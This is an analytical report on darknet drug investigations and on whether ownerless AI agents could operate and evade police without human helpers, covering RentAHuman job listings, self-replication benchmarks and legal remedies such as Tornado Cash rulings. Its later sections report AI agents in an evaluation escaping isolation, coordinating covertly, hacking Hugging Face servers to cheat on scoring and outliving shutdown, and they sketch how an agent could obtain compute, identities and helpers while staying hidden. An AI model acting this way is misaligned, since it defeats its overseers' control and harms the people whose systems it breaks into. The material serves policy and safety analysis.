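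Turrentine was on probation for mining cryptocurrency on State of California computers while he worked for the state, and the terms allowed agents to search his room. They found packing materials, more of the same tablets, and a computer from which he apparently ran five other seller accounts. The computer also held shipping labels for invented businesses whose names were variations on "eBay Store".

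In April 2019 inspectors spotted two parcels from "CPlus eBay Store". The sender had bought the postage at a self-service kiosk, whose records identified the buyer as Turrentine. He evidently stayed free, and CaliPlugMike joined Empire Market a month later.

Leads from San Diego and Orange County connected Turrentine to that account. In December 2019 an inspector in San Diego reported that a darknet seller there was receiving suspicious parcels from "CC101 Parts" in Sacramento. Drug agents in Orange County had seized a parcel from CaliPlugMike with the same return name. Sacramento inspectors looked up when each parcel was posted, checked the surveillance pictures, and saw Turrentine both times.

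Between 4 December and 20 January, law enforcement agents placed eight orders with CaliPlugMike for pills, LSD and marijuana. All eight parcels arrived with "CC101 Parts" as the sender and the same part number on a pouch inside. An inspector reviewed the footage for the first six and saw Turrentine buying the postage each time, his face clearly visible. He wore a Raiders sweatshirt in five of the six recordings. Someone had paid for the first parcel with a debit card. The laboratory found methamphetamine in the pills he sold as Adderall.

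Inspectors also checked Turrentine's incoming mail. On 11 December they took custody of a parcel from New Hampshire, and five days later a judge gave them a warrant to open it. It held about 1,100 tablets. CaliPlugMike later posted the name of the darknet seller who had supplied his Xanax, which gave agents another person to investigate.

The seized parcels addressed to Turrentine connected him to drugs but not to CaliPlugMike, whom the test purchases had connected to a false return address. Investigators needed the pictures from the post offices to link Turrentine to CaliPlugMike. They also traced their payments to accounts Turrentine controlled, which might eventually have identified him even without the parcels.

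The investigation was slow. Fitzpatrick swore his statement in September 2021, almost three years after the first parcel. By April 2020, CaliPlugMike had 904 customer reviews on Empire Market. The alleged offences continued until November 2020, eleven months after inspectors had recognised Turrentine. While agents built a stronger case, customers apparently kept receiving pills that were not what they had ordered.

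### Arrests that start from a seized market

Police also work in the other direction, starting with the records of a market they have closed. JCODE, an American team led by the FBI, has taken part in six international rounds of arrests since 2018 (Lahousse, 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*). The table shows the latest five.

| Operation | Announced | Arrests | Cash and cryptocurrency seized | Closed markets involved |
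|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisrupTor | 2020 | 179 | Over $6.5 million | Wall Street Market |
| Dark HunTOR | 2021 | 150 | About €26 million | DarkMarket |
| SpecTor | 2023 | 288 | $53.4 million | Monopoly Market |
| RapTor | 2025 | 270 | Over $200 million | Nemesis, Tor2Door, Bohemia, Kingdom |
| TorNado | 2026 | 354 | Over $234 million | Archetyp and the four RapTor markets |

German police seized the drug market DarkMarket in 2021. It was a different site from the card site that the FBI had run under the same name. Eurojust reports that the seizure gave investigators "a trove of evidence", which Europol's analysts used to prepare files on the main suspects for national police. They did the same before RapTor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Dark Web Sting Sees 270 Arrested*. However, the magazine puts RapTor's takings at $184 million and counts three seized markets instead of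 four.

The amounts seized have grown much faster than the number of arrests. The US Department of Justice's *International Law Enforcement Operation Targeting Opioid Traffickers on the Darknet* reported that DisrupTor seized over $6.5 million, about a thirty-sixth of the TorNado total. SpecTor seized 850 kilograms of drugs and 117 firearms, according to Merrick Garland, then the US attorney general. TorNado seized more than 5.7 tonnes of drugs and 209 firearms, according to King (2026) in *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*.

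TorNado ran from May 2025 to October 2026. American police made 132 of the arrests, British police 59 and Hungarian police 45. *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Finnish police arrested one person but questioned suspects 159 times. Police had already used leads from four of the five markets in RapTor, and Kingdom had been offline for almost three years when TorNado ended. Police can evidently keep using the same records long after the users have moved elsewhere.

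Police arrested 624 people in RapTor and TorNado, but the published totals do not separate those caught through postal evidence from those caught through market data. Many cases probably involved both, because a market's database lists a seller's nickname and sales but police still have to find the person. Test purchases and post office cameras are good ways to do that. The HumboldtFarms investigators, for example, used server records and stamps.

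Market data can lead police more directly to buyers because it may include their addresses. Hansa's data included about 10,000. DW reports that police also obtained sellers' lists of buyers during SpecTor, and that thousands of those buyers could face prosecution. Other cases start without market data or buyer lists. During TorNado, FBI teams investigating two suspected overdose deaths in Ohio traced the drugs to a darknet seller in North Carolina.

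### What arrests cannot measure

The share of drug parcels that inspectors catch is hard to estimate because nobody can count the ones that get through. Individual cases suggest that many do. The counterfeit Adderall group filled more than 13,000 orders. When police closed Silk Road, 25,000 parcels were on their way to customers, according to Der-Yeghiayan. All eight parcels that agents ordered from CaliPlugMike arrived.

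These examples come from successful sellers, however. A seller whose parcels often went missing would soon have lost his customers and might never have attracted a large investigation. CaliPlugMike's eight parcels also stayed within California, so they didn't pass through customs.

It is just as hard to learn from court papers which clues usually lead to an arrest. The papers cover only sellers whom police caught. If most of them had reused a return address, this would show that reusing one is risky only if sellers who remain free do it less often. Investigators also choose what to reveal. Fitzpatrick writes that his statement "does not set forth all of my knowledge about this matter", since he needed only enough to justify the charges and warrants. Gwern Branwen's list of darknet arrests has the same two problems.

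Reason argues that darknet cases generally begin when someone in the supply chain makes a mistake, gets caught and becomes an informant. The HumboldtFarms case roughly fits. But the Etiking case began with a death, and Fitzpatrick mentions no informant helping the inspectors who stopped Turrentine's first parcel.

### Who gets caught

Inspectors can closely examine only a small part of the mail, and each domestic parcel they want to open may need its own warrant. Inspections are therefore most useful when they already have a suspect or know what to look for. Waiting five days to open the New Hampshire parcel made little difference to a long investigation, but inspectors could not handle every suspicious parcel that way.

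The people seen on post office cameras are often not in charge. In the Adderall case, Rafael Roman pressed pills, packed them and posted orders for two brothers who ran the seller accounts. He received ten years in prison, the same as one of the brothers. Brian McDonald, a Californian who sold fentanyl and cocaine, also hired people to pack and ship his drugs.

Such helpers are more useful to police than Hydra's street couriers were. McDonald worked alongside his accomplices, and the men who posted parcels for HumboldtFarms appeared among Farber's friends on social media, whereas a Hydra courier knew only a clerk's nickname. A Western seller usually has to let a packer handle the stock and the customers' addresses, which is difficult without meeting the packer.

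Christopher Lin, who heads JCODE, told reporters that his team was "going after the big fish". The arrest totals include buyers as well as sellers, so they do not show how often the team succeeds. But one case in the RapTor announcement supports his claim. Michael Ta and Rajiv Srinivasan sold more than 120,000 fentanyl-laced pills to over 1,000 customers, and prosecutors also convicted their two suppliers, who were sentenced to 17 and 15 years in prison.

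Even the largest operation reached few of the people involved. Lahousse reports that Archetyp alone had more than 600,000 users, so even if everyone arrested in TorNado had used it, police would have caught only about one user in 1,700. But sellers who move to a new market still have to send their goods, and an inspector who knows a seller's packaging can recognise it whichever site the order came from.

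## RentAHuman and the work AI agents still need people for

Selling drugs by post requires someone to take the parcels to the post office, so an AI agent in that trade would need a human helper. Since February 2026, agents have been able to look for such helpers on the website RentAHuman, where people list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the profiles, offer someone a job and pay in cryptocurrency. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) names the site's founders as Alexander Liteplo, a software engineer, and Patricia Tani. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* reports that Liteplo built the site in a weekend and that rates range from $5 to $500 an hour.

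A tasker is someone hired online for a single job who may not know its purpose or who the employer is. Taskers could do physical work for an ownerless agent, but police could find and question each of them.

### What the listings asked for

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 job listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. According to the site's data, 99 of them (32.7%) came through programmatic channels, which let software post a job directly. People, or software operating a browser, posted the other 204 through the ordinary web page.

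A person can also write a script that posts jobs, so the 99 listings did not necessarily come from AI agents. But many look automated. The median gap between programmatic listings was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for web listings, and one account posted 20 jobs with a typical gap of 28 seconds. Some listings told workers to send their results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer, a mistake that anyone who read the listings before posting them would probably have noticed.

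The two researchers separately labelled every listing and then compared their answers. They found six kinds of abuse:

| Kind of abuse | Listings | Typical pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts or places for an unknown purpose | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its opening hours |
| Opening accounts in bulk | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts, up to 100 workers at a time |
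| Manipulating social media | 5 | $1 | Following a page, up to 500 workers at a time |
| Abusing referral offers | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange and passing its identity check |
| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Getting round login security | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time login codes |

The median pay was $25 per worker across all the listings, including the harmless ones but excluding two jokes priced at about a million dollars. The paper's count of abusive listings is less certain. The table's figures add up to 35, but Mehta and Deshkumar also report that seven simple screening rules caught 51 abusive listings with one false alarm. They wrote the rules after reading the listings, so the rules would probably be less accurate on new ones.

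A few jobs seem to have come from agents acting with little supervision. An account called Clawdia posted a job for someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. Another account offered $90 for a robot shell design, with the explanation "I need a body". The researchers could not rule out that people were behind these accounts.

The workers had even less information about who was hiring them. RentAHuman labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 who used programmatic channels. A worker questioned by police could therefore hand over some messages and a payment record, but might not know whether the employer was a person. RentAHuman could tell police more, because it handles the payments and can group jobs by account, as Mehta and Deshkumar did using public data alone.

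### How many jobs anyone finished

Only 37 of the 303 listings were marked as completed, and in 35 of those the poster had not formally hired anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters collect the work during the application stage and then close the listing. Others may have closed listings they no longer wanted.

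Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, had similar trouble. He offered to work for as little as $5 an hour and no agents contacted him, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. He then applied for jobs. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic, and sent him ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Adi had an owner, since it was working for a start-up.

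RentAHuman's figures for its size are hard to believe. Gadget Review reports that when the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. By the time Wilkins wrote *Man Lets AI Rent His Body*, the site was advertising over 470,000 people. In an earlier article, Wilkins described watching the claimed number of jobs rise from a few dozen to over 11,000 in less than a week. Mehta and Deshkumar offer a likely explanation for the high job count. On the day they collected their data, the home page showed 12,049 jobs, which was exactly the total number of places for workers in the site's 303 listings. A single listing for 500 social-media followers would have counted as 500 jobs.

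According to Artificial Studio (2026), a software vendor's blog, the German newspaper Die Zeit found no completed jobs and 400,000 fake profiles on RentAHuman. This second-hand account deserves some caution. Liteplo's profile in Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* claims 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks, but neither figure shows that anyone finished a job. RentAHuman's home page advertises more than 787,000 profiles.

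Plenty of people were evidently willing to work for software, since the median listing drew 29 applications. There is much less evidence that an agent could rely on them to get something done.

### Computing power and money

An ownerless agent first needs computing power, because without it the agent is only a set of files. It can get some without recruiting anyone, since Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, has developed a payment system that lets agents rent processors themselves. But the supply is limited, and one company that takes these payments advertises only hundreds of high-end chips, far fewer than the big cloud companies have. The big companies check who their customers are, limit new accounts and look for fraud. For a long-term contract, they generally want a registered business that can pass credit and export checks.

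An agent could also steal computing power by breaking into other people's cloud accounts, as criminals already do. But a sudden jump in use can alert the provider, which can cut off access at once. Moving elsewhere can be slow because a large model's files can take up more than a terabyte, and copying them leaves traces. Small models are easier to move but usually less capable.

An AI agent can therefore get computing power without human accomplices. It still depends on whoever owns the machines, and a court can order that owner to help the police, as French judges did with EncroChat's hosting company.

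An agent can also handle money without a person, as long as it sticks to cryptocurrency. It can create a wallet without identification and might earn from other agents. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a service with automated small payments and lasting reputations, neither of which requires a person. Finding customers is harder. *KI-Bots nerven mit Jobanfragen per Spam* (Heute, 2026) reports that thousands of agents were clogging social-media inboxes with offers of paid services. *KIs sollen autonom Geld verdienen* (Gramsch, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents told to earn money on their own mainly caused problems.

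One experimental chatbot, Truth Terminal, became rich, at least on paper. It built an online following, and the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000. An anonymous user then created a cryptocurrency connected with it and put some in its wallet, and the chatbot's promotion helped drive up the price. Its donors were probably paying for the novelty, so a later agent could not count on similar gifts.

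An agent needs people's help to get ordinary money. Banks and exchanges that hold cryptocurrency for customers must verify the identity of a legal person before they open an account, so an agent would have to use somebody's account or work through a company. If the money came from crime, the agent might also need money mules and, for large sums, several layers of companies. Cryptocurrency is easier to launder. After North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, they laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours, but they had an experienced organisation behind them, which an ownerless agent would lack.

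### Identity checks

In 2025, identity checks were one of the main obstacles to agents running by themselves. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, tested five leading models for Britain's AI Security Institute. It divided self-replication into four parts: getting resources, copying out the model's files, installing them on new machines, and keeping them running for a long time. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions.

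The models could rent cloud servers and write programs that spread by themselves, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat, but might become one if they improved in those areas or had human help.

Those results are now out of date. In 2026 experiments reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, publicly available models broke into other machines and copied themselves onto them. An agent that breaks into a machine doesn't have to pass an identity check to use it. Identity checks still matter to an agent that wants an account in good standing, which it is less likely to lose suddenly than a hacked machine.

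People are optional for that purpose. Better image and video generators may let an agent pass a weak identity check with forgeries, and if not, it could pay someone to complete the check. The RentAHuman listings offered $3 to $5 for joining a cryptocurrency exchange and $150 for a verified account on a financial platform. A real person's name makes an account more convincing, but it also gives police a lead. The person could also close the account, keep the money or report the employer.

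### Hardware and physical goods

A hosting company can switch off a rented machine. To avoid this risk, an agent would have to own its hardware, and it would need people to find a building, take delivery of the chips, install them, connect the power and cooling, and fix what breaks. Even a modest site might cost hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Builders and suppliers may also become suspicious of a customer they can never meet.

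The agent would then have to trust whoever had the keys. Helpers could sell the chips, tell the police or demand more money by threatening to cut the power. Unlike a human owner, an ownerless agent couldn't visit the building or sue.

The agent would also have to choose how many sites to use. One central cluster would need few helpers, but its electricity use and noise might attract attention, and police could shut everything down in one raid. Several small clusters in different countries would be harder to find and close at the same time, just as police struggle to seize all of a botnet's servers. But each site would need its own helpers, which increases the risk that one of them gets caught, grows suspicious, steals or informs on the agent.

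Physical goods also require people. An agent could use an ordinary delivery company instead of recruiting a courier, but someone still has to pack the goods and hand them over. It might copy Hydra and use couriers who know very little, but it would have the same trouble with theft and turnover that Hydra had. An agent can avoid physical goods by selling only digital services.

### North Korea's laptop hosts

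A job done entirely on a computer can still depend on someone in the right place. North Korean remote workers got IT jobs at more than 320 companies in the United States while pretending to live there, and used AI tools to get hired and do the work. They still needed someone in the United States to keep their work laptops in a "laptop farm", so that they could connect from abroad while the laptops appeared to be in the employees' homes.

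The hosts did the least skilled part of the work and took much of the legal risk, since American police could go to their homes but could not reach the workers. In June 2025 American authorities announced that they had broken up a major operation of this kind. An agent posing as an employee would also need a host if the employer sent it a laptop.

The comparison has limits. The workers needed hosts because their employers wanted staff in the United States. An agent can look for customers who don't care where it is, and it doesn't need to earn enough to interest a government. But it would then have to turn down some of the best-paid and most stable work.

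### How far the Hugging Face agents got without helpers

In July 2026, OpenAI accidentally ran the clearest test of what agents can do without human helpers. It was evaluating the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. It had given many of them impossible tasks by mistake. Some of these agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and others used flaws in the same system to get online.

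The agents guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have information about how OpenAI scored the test. They broke in using several security flaws and working login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator access in several groups of machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attack as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system".

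OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what had happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others recruited agents that were running out of time, persuading them to try experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the rest useful information.

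More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in. They could not go to prison, and they seem to have been generally inclined to help other agents. A human gang would struggle to find members like that. So the agents needed no human staff to break into a company.

The agents did need OpenAI's computers. By the morning of 12 July, many of their runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. The agents had also failed to find what they were looking for, which probably contributed to the drop. OpenAI stopped the tests on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the model family mainly responsible and had locked away the model's files, but on 29 July it found one more version running.

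OpenAI owned the agents and controlled the machines, so nobody had to turn an informant or trace a payment. Even so, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended. Its monitoring had raised an alarm about earlier misbehaviour on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that they did not need to stop the test. The authorities also had a company to question. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and that he and 14 others asked it to preserve documents.

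An ownerless agent with the same skills would have had to find its own computing power from the start. We can't judge from the July incident how well those agents would have done this, because they were trying to cheat on a test, not to survive. But they had already broken into somebody else's machines, and an agent trying to keep running could use such machines until their owners noticed.

### Adding up the risk from helpers

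The risk grows as an agent hires more people. Suppose that each helper has an independent 5% chance per year of exposure, meaning that police identify the helper and learn what he or she knows. With *n* helpers, the chance that police expose at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 64% for 20 helpers and 99.4% for 100.

An exposed helper does not always lead police to the core of the operation, which for an ownerless agent means its servers, wallet and files. Let *q* be the share of exposures that do. If each of *n* helpers has a 5% chance of being exposed in a year, the yearly risk to the core is 1 − (1 − 0.05*q*)^*n*. If one exposure in 100 leads to the core, 100 helpers create a yearly risk of about 5%, even though police are almost certain to catch at least one of them.

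| Helpers | Exposures that lead to the core | Yearly chance that police expose at least one helper | Yearly chance that police reach the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 2 | 23% | 12% |
| 20 | 1 in 10 | 64% | 10% |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

These percentages are invented, but they show how five helpers who know a lot, like Silk Road's staff, can be more dangerous to an operation than 100 who know very little, like Hydra's couriers. Small yearly risks also add up. If 100 helpers together create a yearly risk of about 5%, police would have about a 39% chance of reaching the core within ten years.

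The sum assumes that catching one helper does not change the chance of catching another. That is unlikely if the agent hires everybody through the same website or pays them all from the same wallet. Police who obtained the website's records could find all 100 helpers at once and compare what each had done. One helper might know only that a package went to a certain street, but 100 such details together could show where the equipment is. An agent could use separate websites and wallets, but it would then have more accounts to maintain and more chances to make a mistake.

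### What an agent gives up by avoiding people

The best argument that agents will depend on people is about growth and durability, and it allows that a small agent might survive alone. Without people, an agent has no bank account, no building and usually no long-term contract for computing power. It has to run on small rentals, which end if its income stops, or on stolen access, which lasts only until the owner notices. If it grows, it uses more power and makes more payments, which makes it easier to find. Hydra had a central staff to deal with whatever went wrong, but an agent on rented machines would have to fix every failure remotely, and a provider could close its account for reasons unrelated to the police.

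One good argument that agents can escape this weakness is that they need not be large or long-lived to do harm. The Hugging Face attack lasted a few days. An agent could carry out a similar attack on rented machines, lose them all and start again elsewhere, much as booters came back within hours of losing their web addresses. When it needed a person, it could hire a tasker for one errand at around $25. A tasker who didn't know what the errand was for would have little information to give investigators, and might have committed no crime and so have no sentence to bargain down.

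Both arguments seem right, but about different agents. An agent that runs its own data centre, earns a steady income in dollars or trades in physical goods will need people who can betray it, and the methods that worked on Silk Road and Hansa could work again. An agent that breaks into computers and spends only cryptocurrency may have no helpers for police to recruit. Police would then have to rely on the companies that rent out computers and the owners of hacked ones, who have no reason to protect the agent but may not know it is there.

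AI agents could become better able to operate without human helpers. If smaller models can do the same work, an agent will need to find less computing power, and more computing providers may start to accept payment from software without asking who is behind it. Governments could slow this by requiring those providers to check their customers' identities, as banks do. An agent would then need to use a person's identity to rent a machine, which would again give police a person to look for.

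## Tornado Cash and the law when there is nobody to arrest

If an AI agent has no owner and hires nobody, police who trace a crime to it will have nobody to arrest. The nearest legal precedent is Tornado Cash, a mixer that pools many people's cryptocurrency so that outsiders can't tell whose money came out. In 2020 its developers gave up the power to change or switch off its core programs. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on it in 2022, but a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Prosecutors also charged the developers, and a Dutch court sentenced one of them to prison, but the mixer kept running.

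### A program without an off switch

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a network of independent computers that keep a shared public record of payments in a currency called ether. The network also runs smart contracts, programs that make payments automatically when a user triggers them. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeal court's opinion on the sanctions, explains how Tornado Cash uses these contracts. A user sends, say, 100 ether to a contract that accepts only deposits of that size, and receives a password. Anyone who gives the contract the password can withdraw 100 ether to a different address. The public record shows the deposit and the withdrawal but nothing that connects them. If only one person used the contract, the connection would be obvious, so Tornado Cash works well only when it has many users.

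At first the developers could update these contracts. In 2020 they held a "trusted setup ceremony" with more than 1,100 participants and permanently removed their own control. At least twenty contracts became immutable, meaning nobody could alter or delete them. The developers then created an organisation whose members could vote on new projects and some optional features, but not on the mixing contracts. People called relayers paid users' network fees in return for a cut, but users could do without them.

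### The sanctions and the appeal

In August 2022 the Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which barred Americans from dealing with it. The Treasury claimed that North Korean hackers used the software, but not that North Korea owned or controlled it. The hackers had laundered more than $455 million through it, according to *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a Reuters report published by Fidelity.

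The sanctions also affected lawful users. Some had money in the mixer and had to apply for a licence to get it back. Others risked breaking the law because anyone could send them ether through Tornado Cash without their consent. Six users sued, with funding from the exchange Coinbase. One had sent his donation to Ukraine's war effort through the mixer because he feared that Russian hackers would trace it to him.

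The main sanctions law dates from 1977 and lets the president block property in which a foreign country or one of its nationals has an interest. In November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit decided the case on the meaning of "property". Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something a person can own, and that owners can normally keep other people out. Nobody could keep anyone out of the immutable contracts, and the North Korean hackers could withdraw their money even under the sanctions.

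The Treasury replied that its own regulations counted contracts and services as property. The court answered that a contract needs at least two parties, and an immutable smart contract has no second party to make or accept an offer. It also held that a service involves human effort, whereas these programs were tools people used to provide a service. The lower court had compared them to a vending machine. Willett objected that a vending machine has an owner who can restock it, move it or unplug it, and Tornado Cash's creators could do none of this.

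The judges accepted that their decision had "real-world downsides" but said that only Congress could update the law. The decision covers only contracts that nobody controls. The law firm BCLP notes in *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* that many decentralised organisations keep some control over their services, so the reasoning would probably not protect them. Developers who keep the ability to update their contracts may expose them to sanctions again, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*.

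The Treasury did not appeal. According to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025), it left the sanctions in place for four more months and lifted them on 21 March 2025, saying that it was using its discretion. The Treasury argued in its *Notice* (2025) to the trial court that the case was now moot. The trial judge disagreed. In late April 2025 he ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and permanently barred the Treasury from enforcing them.

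### The developers

Dutch police arrested Alexey Pertsev, one of the three main developers, in August 2022. In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court's announcement, says that criminals had laundered more than $2 billion through the software he developed and maintained. According to a translation in Blockworks' *Alexey Pertsev found guilty of money laundering, faces 64 months in prison*, the judges found that he had "consciously accepted the significant chance" that the ether came from crime. They did not need to show that he knew where each deposit came from.

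Pertsev left custody in early 2025 to prepare his appeal. *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, published in 2026 by the DeFi Education Fund, which sides with the developers, reports that the court had not set a hearing date and that the appeal might come in 2027. His lawyer, Judith de Boer, pointed out that people kept using the smart contracts after he went to prison. She asked whether a programmer should be responsible forever for what others do with code he can no longer change. The prosecution's best answer is that Pertsev helped make the code unchangeable. If giving up control also ended liability, developers of criminal tools could easily escape prosecution.

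American prosecutors charged the other two, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, in August 2023. Two years later a New York jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. The jury could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions, so prosecutors could retry him on those.

A mixer with an operator is a simpler target. Roman Sterlingov ran one called Bitcoin Fog, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld his conviction. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that the judges found the forensic evidence linking him to the service reliable enough.

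An AI agent with no owner resembles Tornado Cash in having nobody in charge, but it would be easier to shut down. A smart contract is a small program stored in every full copy of the Ethereum record, so switching off one computer does not stop it. A capable AI model runs on machines that somebody owns and can turn off. The court's reasoning about property would not protect servers or coins either, since people can own both. That reasoning would matter more if an agent put part of its operation, such as the rules for spending its money, into an immutable contract.

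### What an arrest supplies

Police would still lose a lot if they had nobody to arrest. The earlier cases show what an arrest can give them, though few arrests provided everything listed in the table.

| What an arrest can supply | Example | What police could use against an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Custody, which stops the person from rebuilding | Kelihos did not return after Peter Levashov's arrest | Shutting down every copy they can find |
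| Deterrence | A booter operator quit because the business had become too risky | Pressure on the people and companies that supply it |
| Questioning | Hansa's administrators handed over their logins | Logs and stored messages |
| A plea bargain and cooperation | Hector Monsegur helped to convict other hackers | Evidence from taskers, who may know very little |
| Devices seized while unlocked | Ross Ulbricht's laptop held his signing key | A copy of a running server, if the host helps |
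| Forfeiture through conviction | A judge ordered Ulbricht to forfeit about $184 million | A case against the money itself |

Cooperation would be the hardest to replace. Monsegur could ask other hackers new questions whenever the FBI needed more evidence, but a server's logs contain only what the agent recorded. Forfeiture would also be weaker. After a conviction, an American court can order the defendant to pay a sum equal to the proceeds of the crime, even if the original money is gone. Without a defendant, the government can take only property it can find and connect to a crime.

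### Court orders that need no defendant

The government can take that property through an in rem action, a legal proceeding against the property itself, which needs no accused person. In an American civil forfeiture case, the government has to show that the property was more likely than not linked to a crime. Anyone with a claim to the property can contest the case, and if nobody does, the government usually wins by default. This procedure would suit an ownerless agent's wallet, but a judgment alone cannot move cryptocurrency. Police also need the wallet's private key, which they might find on a seized server, or the help of a company that holds the funds or can freeze them.

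Companies can sometimes help quickly. According to CryptoHow's *Binance-hack* (2026), North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, and about two weeks later a judge had approved the American seizure of $1.2 billion of it. That was at most a fifth of the stolen money.

Police need a court order to seize a web address or a server, and the company that manages the address or owns the machine must be within the court's reach. The booter cases showed that operators who are still free can reopen within hours. The Treasury's original list included Tornado Cash's website, but people could still use the contracts without it. An agent that never offered a service to the public might not have a website for police to seize.

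Victims can also sue without knowing who harmed them. American courts allow suits against "John Does" and English courts against "persons unknown", and Microsoft used such suits to take servers and web addresses from TrickBot and Lumma. The claimant has to show harm and find a way to notify the defendants, such as a message to an email address or a wallet. In practice, a court order in such a suit matters because companies must obey it. If no person is behind an AI agent, a suit against unknown persons may rest on a mistake, but the claimant and the judge would seldom know this at the start.

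These suits can harm people who had no chance to defend themselves. In *Jones v Persons Unknown*, an English court gave a claimant 98.2 bitcoin that came from Kyrrex, a cryptocurrency exchange that was never a party to the case. The Court of Appeal set the judgment aside in October 2026, according to Brooke Law Group (2026), the firm that represented Kyrrex. An ownerless agent would not appear in court to dispute a claim, so judges would have to check especially carefully whose money they were awarding.

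If an agent runs on hacked computers, police may need a warrant to remove it, like the one the FBI obtained for Qakbot. Since 2016, American judges have been able to issue a single warrant covering damaged computers in five or more court districts. But an agent might lack an update channel like the one the FBI used against Qakbot, or might run on computers abroad that an American warrant does not cover.

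A warrant also generally requires evidence of a crime, and hacking laws punish people who act knowingly or intentionally. A defence lawyer or sceptical judge might therefore argue that no crime takes place when software breaks into a computer on its own. Police could usually answer that they have not ruled out a human hacker. A law that explicitly allowed judges to order the removal of dangerous software would be safer than relying on that answer.

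Sanctions are probably the worst fit. Under the 1977 law, the Treasury can act only on property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and an ownerless agent has no nationality. The Treasury could still sanction foreign people or companies that knowingly supplied the agent, but it would have to identify them, and sanctions do not stop a program from running.

Orders to providers look more promising. A court can require a hosting company to preserve records, copy a disk or cut off a customer. But police have to know which company is involved, and the company has to be in a jurisdiction that will enforce the order. An agent with copies at ten companies could survive if even one refused or reacted slowly. Still, OpenAI stopped many of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack by shutting down their runs, without anyone having to prove the agents guilty.

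### Taskers who do not know the plan

When an AI agent hires people to carry out parts of a crime, police can question them, but perhaps nobody can be convicted. Krook (2026) examines this problem, mainly under English law, in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. He imagines a bank robbery in which one tasker rents a van, another drives it somewhere, and a third teaches someone to pick locks. None of these jobs has to look criminal to the person doing it.

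Under English law, someone who carries out part of a crime without knowing it is an innocent agent, and the law treats whoever used that person as having committed the crime. In an old case that Krook describes, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate some and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife, who did not know about the poison.

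The rule works because a guilty person is using the innocent one. If an AI agent hires the taskers, responsibility passes to software, which in law has no mind and cannot commit a crime. The developer may not have foreseen the crime, and the user may not have intended it. Krook calls the result, a crime for which nobody is responsible, a "responsibility gap", a term he takes from the philosopher Andreas Matthias.

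The gap does not protect taskers who know what they are doing. An English court can convict a helper even if it cannot convict whoever gave the instructions, as long as the helper knew the essential facts of the crime. Krook adds that deliberately not asking questions may count as knowledge.

A recent Dutch case shows how hard it can be to draw this line. In April 2026 an appeal court acquitted a man who had let others use his bank card, through which about €9,316 of allegedly criminal money had passed. Drimble's *Geen voorwaardelijk opzet op witwassen ondanks aanmerkelijke kans* (2026) reports that the court accepted there was a considerable chance of money laundering, but did not find that he intended it, even in the weaker sense that Dutch law allows. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev because it found that he had consciously accepted such a chance. A tasker hired for one errand, with less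 time and information than a software developer, would often have a better defence than Pertsev.

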